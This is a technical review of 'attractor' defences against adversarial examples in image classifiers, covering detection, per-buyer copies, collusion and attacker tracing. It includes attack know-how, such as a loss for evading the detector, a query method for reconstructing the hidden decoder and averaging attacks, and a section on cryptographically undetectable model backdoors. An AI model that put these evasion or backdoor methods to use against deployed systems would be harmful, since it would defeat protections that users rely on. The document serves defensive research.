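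Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, called DEEPSEC's results fundamentally flawed. The platform tested every defence with adversarial examples made on undefended models, and errors in some of its attacks and defences made them look weaker than they were. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the controversy, used the corrected attacks in their own tests, and quoted DEEPSEC's results only for detectors facing attackers who were unaware of them.

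That restriction solves part of the problem. LID and MagNet leave the classifier unchanged, so examples made on the undefended classifier fairly test them against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The errors are harder to dismiss, because the quoted figures and the new ones may come from different versions of the same attack, and a faulty version of a detector would do worse than the real one.

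The comparison with trapdoors is closer. Both defences caught every CIFAR-10 example from FGSM, PGD, BPDA and SPSA. Attractors also caught all the CW and Elastic Net examples when Zhang and colleagues used the trapdoor paper's settings, while trapdoors caught 96.2% and 95.0%. These results come from separate experiments, so a gap of a few points does not establish which detector is better. The attacks also differed, because Zhang and colleagues list the first four as untargeted, whereas Shan and colleagues aimed every attack at a protected label.

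### Signs of misleading gradients

Several of the MNIST results match the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018. CW has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so it should always succeed, yet it fooled the combined model in only 12.9% of attempts. Elastic Net succeeded in 4.5%. SPSA, which does not use gradients, succeeded about three times as often as PGD (21.1% against 6.9%). OptMargin fooled the same model in 96.4% of attempts, so the other attacks had missed adversarial examples that existed.

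Zhang and colleagues count the low success rates as a benefit, since the attractors are meant to trap the attacker's search. They also distinguish their method from defences that remove the gradient. Their model has a smooth gradient almost everywhere, and BPDA, which replaces missing gradients, did not help the attacker. The distinction is fair, but an attacker can still get past a misleading gradient by finding search directions another way.

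### Attackers who see the verdict

Zhang and colleagues also ran all 18 attacks against a service that shows attackers the final label after any repair. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose to 3.3% for DeepFool, 6.3% for PGD, 22.7% for OptMargin and 27.6% for the targeted momentum attack. The highest rate was 28.1%, for universal adversarial perturbations (UAP), where the attacker computes one change and adds it to every image.

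These rates probably count only examples that also evade the detector. The unaware version of UAP fooled the combined model in 87.0% of attempts. The detector caught 94.4% of those examples, but the recovery rule restored the right label for only 10.9% of those caught. A service that only replaced the label, without rejecting the image or raising an alarm, would therefore have given a wrong label in about 78% of all attempts, making it much more exposed than the 28.1% suggests.

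Recovery was also poor for most targeted attacks. For these, Zhang and colleagues propose returning the label predicted by the original classifier C alone, instead of using the lowest-score rule for untargeted attacks. They argue that an attack mostly changes the decoder's scores, not C's. If the low recovery rates on CIFAR-10 were obtained with this rule, however, the attacks had often changed C's prediction too.

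Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers who saw the repaired label had to change the images more. The average L2 change for successful CW examples on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.17 to 0.38. That is still only about a fifth of what the usual budget allows, since changing every pixel by 8 levels gives an L2 change of about 1.74.

A more serious result for the defence comes from Sign-OPT, an attack that uses only the model's final labels. It starts from an image with a wrong label and moves it gradually closer to the original, so it always produces an adversarial example and is best judged by the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 1,000 images from each dataset, with up to 40,000 queries per image. When the attack did not account for the detector, the detector caught 94.7% of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 99.6% on MNIST, at a false positive rate of 0.5%. These rates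 are higher than the weak pull on local density would suggest.

They then gave Sign-OPT the detector's decision and the recovered label. On MNIST, the average change rose from 1.38 without a defence to 8.04, which would visibly damage a digit. On CIFAR-10, it rose only from 0.102 to 0.251. If these are L2 distances on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, as the CW figures appear to be, 0.251 is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 1.2 levels on the 0–255 scale. An attacker with enough queries could therefore defeat the whole system on CIFAR-10 with changes that nobody would see, without using gradients or knowing anything about the watermark.

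### Taking the model apart

It is simpler for a white-box attacker to delete the decoder and attack C alone. Suppose the resulting image makes C give "dog" 0.90 and "cat" 0.05. The decoder's scores are too small to change that order, so "dog" also wins in the combined model. The search never involved the decoder, so it was not optimised to write one message into the image or erase another, and the scores the detector checks will probably be ordinary.

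Zhang and colleagues accept that a model without its attractors is about as weak as an undefended one. They answer by merging the classifier and the decoder into one network. Both tasks share every layer except the last, and each has its own last layer with one output per label plus an extra output. Training alternates between the two tasks:

- The classifier's last layer learns to give each photograph its label and to send watermarks to the extra output.
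- The decoder's last layer learns to identify each watermark and to send photographs to the extra output.

The owner then adds the two last layers, weight by weight, and removes the extra output. A last layer without an activation function only computes weighted sums, so adding the weights also adds the scores. Suppose the shared layers produce the values (2, 1) for an image. If the classifier's weights for "dog" are (0.5, 0.1) and the decoder's are (0, 0.4), the two scores are 1.1 and 0.4. The merged weights are (0.5, 0.5), which give 1.5. An attacker who sees only the merged weights cannot tell how much of each came from the decoder.

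The merged networks kept most of their accuracy, 98.3% on MNIST and 89.1% on CIFAR-10, but gave much less protection than the unmerged ones. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's overall success rate rose from 1.9% to 38.5% and OptMargin's from 18.1% to 29.9%. On MNIST, PGD fooled the merged network in every attempt, up from 6.9% of attempts on the unmerged one, so the attractors no longer trapped the search. PGD's undetected success rate rose from 0% to 24.4%.

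Two changes in the design could explain this. The merged networks use a spread-spectrum decoder instead of QIM, with the distance

D(x, m) = Σ αᵢ (xᵢ − mᵢ)²

This distance is lowest only where the image equals the message. Each label therefore has one distant attractor, whereas QIM has many scattered among the images. The training also specifies only which label each photograph or watermark should receive. It does not require the gradient at a photograph to point towards a watermark, the condition that Zhang and colleagues had found missing from trapdoors. They checked the gradients of the unmerged model but report no check for the merged one.

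To counter DeepFool, the attractor defence adds an extra threshold on the gap between the model's scores, which reportedly reduces the attack's success to 0%. The threshold presumably catches the near-tie in scores that DeepFool leaves at the boundary between two labels. An attacker who knew about the threshold could continue a little further past the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that someone could find a way around the merging. They knew of no attack that separates the two parts, but had no proof that separation is hard. They also said the method would not extend easily to more complicated networks. They assumed that the attacker lacks the training data, because anyone who has it can train a classifier without attractors.

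### Smoothing away the bumps

An attacker can weaken the attractors by averaging the gradient, without separating anything. At a quantisation step of 3, the codewords for one bit lie 6 levels apart, so the pull on a pixel reverses every 3 levels. If the attacker averages the gradient over copies of the image in which that pixel takes values spread evenly across 6 levels, the pulls cancel. The pull from the larger step of 128 mostly remains.

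Zhang and colleagues tested this with modified versions of PGD. One averages the gradients from successive steps, another averages them over random points near the image, and a third does both. The table gives the overall success rates at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

| Averaging | MNIST, unmerged | MNIST, merged | CIFAR-10, unmerged | CIFAR-10, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over steps | 17.6% | 36.6% | 22.5% | 44.3% |
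| Over nearby points | 6.3% | 38.3% | 6.9% | 46.0% |
| Both | 20.7% | 39.2% | 24.3% | 46.2% |

Ordinary PGD had succeeded in only 0.1% of attempts on the unmerged CIFAR-10 model. Smoothing may not explain the whole increase, because the modified attacks also let each pixel change by a different amount and restarted until they fooled the model. They still didn't take the detector into account. An attacker who could see the detector's output could keep restarting until an example also passed the detector.

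Zhang and colleagues attribute the unmerged model's better results to its two step sizes, and note that the detector still caught more than half of the examples made on the merged model. An owner therefore has to choose between the QIM version, which resists smoothing better but is easy to take apart, and a version that is harder to take apart but misses nearly half of the smoothed attacks.

### Transfer from another model

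Transfer attacks avoid the attractors because the attacker takes gradients from a substitute model without attractors. Zhang and colleagues trained substitutes with the same architecture as the target on similar data. They replaced MNIST with USPS, another set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 with CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. They tested the resulting adversarial examples on an undefended classifier, on the merged network, and on the merged network with an adversarially trained classifier added to its detector. The table gives the success rates for CIFAR-10.

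| Attack | Undefended | Merged | Merged, with trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 76.1% | 73.3% | 12.6% |
| PGD, untargeted | 62.9% | 59.0% | 13.2% |
| Momentum FGSM, untargeted | 75.7% | 73.9% | 20.1% |
| Momentum FGSM, targeted | 14.3% | 14.8% | 2.4% |
| CW, targeted | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Elastic Net, targeted | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Attractors made almost no difference to transfer. In the trapdoor tests, at most 3% of the examples made on a clean model worked on the trapdoored one, but those tests used targeted attacks, which can transfer much less often than untargeted ones. With the same budget, targeted Momentum FGSM transferred about a fifth as often as the untargeted version. CW and Elastic Net transferred about 3% of the time even to an undefended classifier, which is another reason to doubt whether trapdoors blocked any transfer.

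The size of the changes probably matters too. FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by up to 25.5 levels here, but only by up to 8 in the trapdoor tests. Larger changes usually transfer better because they push an image further past the boundaries of both models. The training data does not explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues trained their substitutes on different images, which should have made transfer harder.

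The detector flags an image when the added classifier and the merged network label it differently, so an attacker has to make both give the same wrong answer. Most of the protection must come from the added classifier, since the merged network alone barely reduced transfer. Zhang and colleagues did not test the classifier with an ordinary network in place of the merged one, a pairing that could have done about as well. They also did not test an informed attacker, who could generate examples on an ordinary substitute and an adversarially trained one together.

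The two models can also disagree on clean images, which causes false alarms. If the added classifier labelled 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and the merged network 89.1%, they would disagree on at least 4.1% of those images. Zhang and colleagues expect few false alarms because both models are accurate, but they don't report a false positive rate for the combination.

### What cryptographic obfuscation could hide

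Cryptography offers a stronger way to hide the decoder, at least in theory. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour it came from. An owner could apply it to the sum of the classifier and the decoder, so that an attacker could run the result but not find the decoder inside. Zhang and colleagues mention this option but set it aside because it requires heavy computation and had no well-accepted candidate construction.

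The second objection became much weaker in August 2020, when *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to obfuscate any program of practical size, provided that four established cryptographic assumptions hold. Researchers had proposed constructions since 2013, but other researchers kept breaking them (Quanta Magazine, *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography*, 2020).

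The amount of computation obfuscation requires is still an obstacle. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that their method makes one computationally heavy step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, but they still describe obfuscation as far from practical in a June 2026 revision. The 2026 roadmap for *Machina iO*, PSE's project to make obfuscation usable, set a target of programs with at least 64 bits of input, while a CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits. Security against quantum computers is also unsettled. Lattice-based candidates are the main hope for it, but Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that the existing ones all rest on new assumptions, many of which have already been broken.

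Even fast and perfect obfuscation would solve only part of the problem, because attackers could still learn from the model's outputs. With QIM, they could probably recover the messages this way. An attacker could take one image, vary a single pixel value through six neighbouring brightness levels and record the scores. The classifier's contribution should change smoothly, while the decoder's rises and falls with the distance to the nearest codeword, and the position of the peak shows the message bit for that pixel value. Repeating this for all 3,072 pixel values takes 18,432 runs, each of which returns scores for all ten labels. The attacker could then build an imitation of the decoder. No one appears to have tried this, and rounding the scores would make it harder.

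Zhang and colleagues suggest that secure obfuscation could make high robustness possible, and ask whether the real difficulty of defending against adversarial examples lies in obfuscation. Their own results are evidence against this, because hiding the decoder would stop neither transfer attacks, which don't require access to the protected model's internals, nor Sign-OPT, which uses only the model's outputs.

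### Undetectable backdoors

Research on backdoors has found more efficient ways to hide a secret in a model's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that a trainer can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model that no efficient test of the model's answers can detect. For some models built on random features, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data.

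That stronger result covered only networks with one hidden layer. Two papers from May 2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, extend the approach to modern image classifiers. In July, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) went further for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random projection, with a backdoor that changes the weights' statistics so little that even someone with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell the weights with it from those without it.

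These backdoors serve almost the opposite purpose to an attractor. In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, someone who holds the secret can find very different inputs that the network maps to nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such inputs in a reasonable time. An attractor has to draw in attackers who don't know the secret, using only the gradient. If ordinary attacks never reach the planted weakness, the owner has nothing to detect.

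Hiding a planted weakness also leaves the model's natural ones in place. Bogdanov and colleagues note that in one of the 2022 constructions, an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The owner of an attractor model would need a decoder that resists removal, still steers attacks and covers the natural weaknesses. None of these papers claims to have a decoder that does all three.

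### An attack that nobody has published

As of December 2026, no one outside the original group appears to have published an attack on attractors or a replication of the tests. The group's later papers, including *Adaptive Attractors* (2023), mainly study attacks that transfer between differently protected copies of a model.

The lack of a published break is weak evidence that the defence is sound. After breaking thirteen other defences, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated set of attacks can replace an attack designed for the particular defence. Zhang and colleagues let attackers see the detector's answers but never gave them its parameters, which include the decoder.

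An attacker with those parameters could search for an image that C mislabels while keeping the decoder's scores within the three limits that the detector checks. One way is to minimise

ℓ(t, C(x′)) + c · [max(0, max w − U) + max(0, L − min w) + max(0, sd(w) − σ₀)]

where t is the wrong label the attacker wants, w = W(x′) holds the decoder's scores, sd is their standard deviation and c sets the weight of the penalties. The penalties are zero for most clean images, so the search starts with the detector already satisfied and only has to keep it that way. It could then use the gradient of C, which the attractors do not affect.

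## Giving each user a copy with different attractors

Attractors may be better at stopping an attack from spreading than at preventing it. Zhang and colleagues pursued this narrower aim in 2021, for the case where a seller supplies a classifier to many buyers and one buyer searches their own copy for adversarial examples to use against the others. The seller puts different attractors in each copy, so that an example that fools one copy should fail on the rest. This use of attractors is no longer meant to protect the copy under attack, and it drops the detector.

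*Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car owner who uses their own car to work out how to alter a road sign, then defaces a real sign to trick passing cars. Such attacks are easy when every user has an identical copy of the model. Gmail ran its file-type classifier, Magika, with the same weights that Google had published. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file. Against the defended model that Gmail now uses, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

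Zhang and colleagues assume that buyers see only the labels their copy returns, because it runs on the seller's server or inside tamper-proof hardware. The attacker doesn't know the training data and can send about a million queries to their own copy, but has only one or a few attempts on the victim's. The method doesn't protect a victim whose copy answers the attacker's queries freely, because the attacker can then attack that copy directly.

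### Writing attractors into a copy

Every copy contains the same trained classifier C. For each buyer i, the seller picks a secret random seed and uses it to generate watermark messages for every label. The seller then adds the resulting decoder Rᵢ to C, as in the original attractor defence, and normalises the sum to get the buyer's copy, Mᵢ.

The decoder now multiplies the image by several secret random patterns and quantises the totals instead of single pixels. With a step of 10, the codewords are at 5, 15, 25 and so on, so moving a total from 23 towards 25 raises the label's score. Another buyer's copy uses different patterns, so the same change to the image might move its totals towards a codeword, away from one or hardly at all.

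Zhang and colleagues checked this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images by comparing the loss gradients of two copies at each image. With different QIM attractors, the cosine between the gradients was usually close to 0, so attacks on the two copies would start in almost unrelated directions. Two classifiers trained from different random seeds had more similar gradients on average. Spread-spectrum decoders worked less well, and the two gradients were nearly identical for some images.

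Training a separate classifier for each user takes more time and storage than giving each user a different set of attractors. Each new VGG-19 classifier took 3,800 seconds to train and 78 megabytes to store. A new set of attractors needed no training, took up two kilobytes, and added 0.4 milliseconds to the 3.5 milliseconds the network takes per image. The attractors lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8% to 95.3% on GTSRB traffic signs. The original attractor defence lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.1 percentage points.

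A seller could also train the copies jointly to have different weaknesses, as Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) did for a set of models in *What's in the box?!*. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* that joint training generally requires the owner to fix the number of models in advance and takes a lot of computation beyond about three. Attractors don't limit the number of copies in this way.

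### How often an attack carries over

The replication rate is the share of examples fooling the attacker's copy that also fool the victim's. Zhang and colleagues measured it for three untargeted attacks that use only the model's output labels. The boundary attack starts from a wrongly labelled image and moves along the boundary between labels towards the original. HopSkipJump uses many queries to estimate which direction to move, and GeoDA uses the boundary's geometry.

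| Attack | Dataset | Separate training | Different attractors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GeoDA | CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Boundary | GTSRB | 5.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| HopSkipJump | GTSRB | 7.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| GeoDA | GTSRB | 7.8% | 8.4% | 2.3% |

Attractors with QIM decoders did better than separate training in five of the six tests, with almost no drawback. When spread-spectrum decoders were used instead, between 13.5% and 47.7% of the adversarial examples carried over from one copy to another.

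The attacker's own copy was nearly as vulnerable as before. HopSkipJump and GeoDA still succeeded against it in 95% to 98% of attempts, and the boundary attack succeeded in 59% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on traffic signs.

The low replication rates may be partly due to the attacks used. All three look for small changes, and an attacker who pushed inputs further into the wrong label might do much better. Ding and colleagues expect models trained on the same data from different starting weights to share many weaknesses. That is hard to reconcile with the 5.5% in the first row unless the choice of attack matters a great deal.

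### Buyers who pool their copies

Several buyers, or one buyer with several accounts, can weaken the attractors by averaging the outputs of their copies. Leaving out the normalisation, the average of k copies is

C(x) + (R₁(x) + R₂(x) + … + Rₖ(x)) / k

Averaging k copies leaves the shared classifier C at full weight but reduces the weight of each copy's attractors to 1/k of its original value. An attack on the average therefore depends more on C's weaknesses, which the victim's copy shares, and less on attractors that the victim's copy does not contain.

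The attractors as a whole fade more slowly than 1/k, because there are k sets of them. Suppose each decoder's gradient is four times as long as the classifier's, and all these gradients are at right angles to one another. The sum of the k decoder gradients is then 4√k times as long as the classifier's gradient, and dividing by k leaves 4/√k. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the classifier's own is

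1 / √(1 + 16/k)

This is 0.24 for one copy, 0.33 for two and 0.62 for ten. Two colluders gain little, but ten already follow the shared classifier quite closely.

Zhang and colleagues tested collusion by running DeepFool on the averaged outputs and keeping only the examples that fooled every colluding copy. DeepFool needs gradients, so they assumed the colluders had reconstructed their copies' parameters. The examples fooled another buyer's copy more often as the number of colluders grew, but the increase was slower than for separately trained copies without attractors. The attractor copies in this test also had separately trained classifiers, so the colluders could exploit only what those classifiers had in common.

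*Adaptive Attractors*, the group's 2023 follow-up, measured how much the classifier and the attractors each contributed to the change in the true label's score during attacks on CIFAR-10. Successful examples fell into two distinct groups. In the larger group, nearly all the change came from the attractors. The smaller group seemed to consist of images that were already near a decision boundary, where the classifier mattered more. When an attacker combined eight copies instead of using one, the attractors' contribution in the larger group shrank slightly but noticeably. The success rate still rose linearly with the number of copies, and the paper extrapolates that it would eventually reach 100%.

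### Weights that follow a U-shaped curve

The proposed repair replaces the decoder's fixed weight with one that changes from image to image:

Mᵢ(x) = (C(x) + α(x) · Rᵢ(x)) / ‖C(x) + α(x) · Rᵢ(x)‖₁

The weight α depends mainly on the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities. It is high when the gap is close to 0 or 1 and barely above zero in between.

The left arm of the U covers images near a boundary, where the classifier's probabilities change fastest and would otherwise dominate the search. Few clean images lie there, so strong attractors do little harm to accuracy. The seller sets the weight by raising α until average accuracy on training images with a gap below 0.2 has dropped by 0.5%.

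The right arm covers images that the classifier labels confidently, which is where most attacks start. Here the seller can calculate how much weight the label will bear:

α = (1 − ε) · (highest − second-highest probability) / (max Rᵢ(x) − min Rᵢ(x))

where ε is a small number. If C gives "cat" 0.97 and "dog" 0.01, the gap is 0.96. If the decoder's scores run from 0.2 to 0.8, their range is 0.6, and with ε at 0.05 the weight is 1.52. In the worst case the decoder gives "cat" 0.2 and "dog" 0.8. The totals are then 1.27 and 1.23, so "cat" still wins, but only just. The attractors are as strong as they can be without changing the label.

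The weight also changes as the attack alters the image. *Adaptive Attractors* suggests that this keeps changing the search's target, so the search may loop without making progress.

The DeepFool collusion test on CIFAR-10 again assumed that colluders had near-complete knowledge of their copies. The success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies. The second test used a boundary attack that uses only labels and requires the image to stay misclassified on every colluding copy. The attack could handle only ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on traffic signs. Its success rate rose much more gradually than with fixed weights, but *Adaptive Attractors* does not establish whether it was levelling off or still climbing slowly.

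Averaging still divides each copy's attractors by k, so the new weights raise the starting point without stopping the decline. The levelling off is probably due more to the victim's copy. Just past the classifier's boundary, the victim's own attractors now strongly affect the label, and colluders cannot learn those attractors from their own copies.

However, the same rule leaves a weakness. If C gives an image a wrong label by a wide margin, the formula for α prevents any copy's attractors from overturning it, because they have almost no weight in the middle of the U. An example that C mislabels with some confidence should therefore fool every copy built on C. DeepFool stops just past a boundary, where the attractors are strong, so the 15% figure may not hold for colluders who search further past it. *Adaptive Attractors* argues that a search designed to avoid the attractors would get stuck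 in the middle of the curve, but it reports no test of a search for confident mistakes. Separately trained classifiers would make this attack harder, but they require the extra training that attractors were meant to avoid.

For a single attacker, the new weights lowered GeoDA's replication rate from 9.2% to 4.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 8.4% to 2.0% on traffic signs, and left the other two attacks at or below their earlier rates. Accuracy improved slightly, to 95.1% and 95.4%. The attacker's own copy also became harder to fool, although that was not the aim, with the three attacks now succeeding in 26% to 44% of attempts. Multiplying GeoDA's success rate on the attacker's copy by its replication rate gives its chance of fooling the victim's copy, which fell from 8.7% to 1.1% on CIFAR-10.

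Part of this improvement may come from a change in the test. The 2023 experiments limited the attacker to an L2 change of 1.0, or about 4.6 levels per pixel value if spread evenly. The fixed-weight comparison figures are identical to those from 2021, when Zhang and colleagues mentioned no such limit. As of December 2026, there appears to be no independent test of adaptive attractors.

Ding and colleagues study a similar problem, in which an owner replaces a model each time it leaks and the attacker collects the old versions. They train each version on the original data plus synthetic images chosen to give it different weaknesses, and report much better resistance than earlier methods. Their method trains every version from scratch, which is reasonable for an occasional replacement but not for thousands of buyers.

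### Tracing an example to its source

If an attack does carry over, the seller may still be able to work out which buyer made it, which cryptographers call traitor tracing. In 2019, Shumailov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 5,000 adversarial images to recognise which of *Sitatapatra*'s differently keyed models had produced each one. Large, coarse changes were the easiest to attribute.

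Fang and colleagues, who include members of the attractor group, built copies for this purpose. Each copy adds a "tracer" to the shared classifier. The tracer is a small network trained so that slight noise changes its output sharply, which makes it easier to attack than the classifier. Every copy uses the same tracer but with its outputs in a different order. The investigator takes the label an adversarial example now receives, say "dog", and the runner-up, say "cat", which is probably the true label. They subtract each copy's tracer score for "cat" from its score for "dog". If one buyer's tracer gives 0.7 − (−0.6) = 1.3 and another's gives 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, the first buyer is the suspect.

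With five copies and the strongest tracer weight, this method identified the right copy for 90% to 98% of examples across three datasets and four attacks, compared with 20% by guessing. With ten copies, accuracy was still above 96% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Reordering ten outputs gives at most 90 sufficiently different copies. The paper's supplement, *Tracing the Origin* (2023), avoids this limit by scrambling blocks of the tracer's input image, and reports accuracies of 98.8% and 99.8% for two attacks on five CIFAR-10 copies.

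The overall tracing rates include many examples that fooled only the copy they came from. These do no harm to other buyers and are trivial to trace, since the investigator only has to check which copy misclassifies them. Of 1,000 HopSkipJump examples, 108 also fooled other copies, and the method traced 81 of these (75%). For another attack, QEBA, it traced 94% of the 342 examples that fooled other copies.

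Collusion also makes tracing less accurate. When two buyers looked for an example that fooled both their copies, tracing accuracy fell from 98% to 50%. It returned to 97.5% when Fang and colleagues trained a different classifier for each copy, but this again gives up the saving from sharing one classifier.

*Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) marks copies with random masks instead. Each copy ignores a different set of pixels, so changing those pixels does little to help an attack on it. *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024), a student project, extends this to buyers who each make an adversarial example and then combine them, for instance by averaging. Pixels that both copies ignore should stay nearly unchanged. With ten copies, the method identified a single attacker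 in 91% to 97% of cases. It identified both members of a pair in 56% to 85% of cases on average, compared with about 2% by guessing.

That method needs the original image and the number of colluders, and the number of clues falls quickly as colluders are added. If each copy ignores half the pixels, two copies share a quarter of all pixels and three share only an eighth. The masks also reduced one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 81%.

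Work on related problems has run into the same difficulty. *BlackCATT* (2026), which traces leaked copies of models rather than adversarial examples, describes standard watermark embedding as inherently vulnerable to collusion. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) shows that averaging several users' marked recordings can produce a mark that belongs to someone outside the group. Tracing adversarial examples could also identify the wrong person. Fang and colleagues' rule always picks the copy with the largest difference, so it would identify a buyer even if the attacker had computed the example on their own model.
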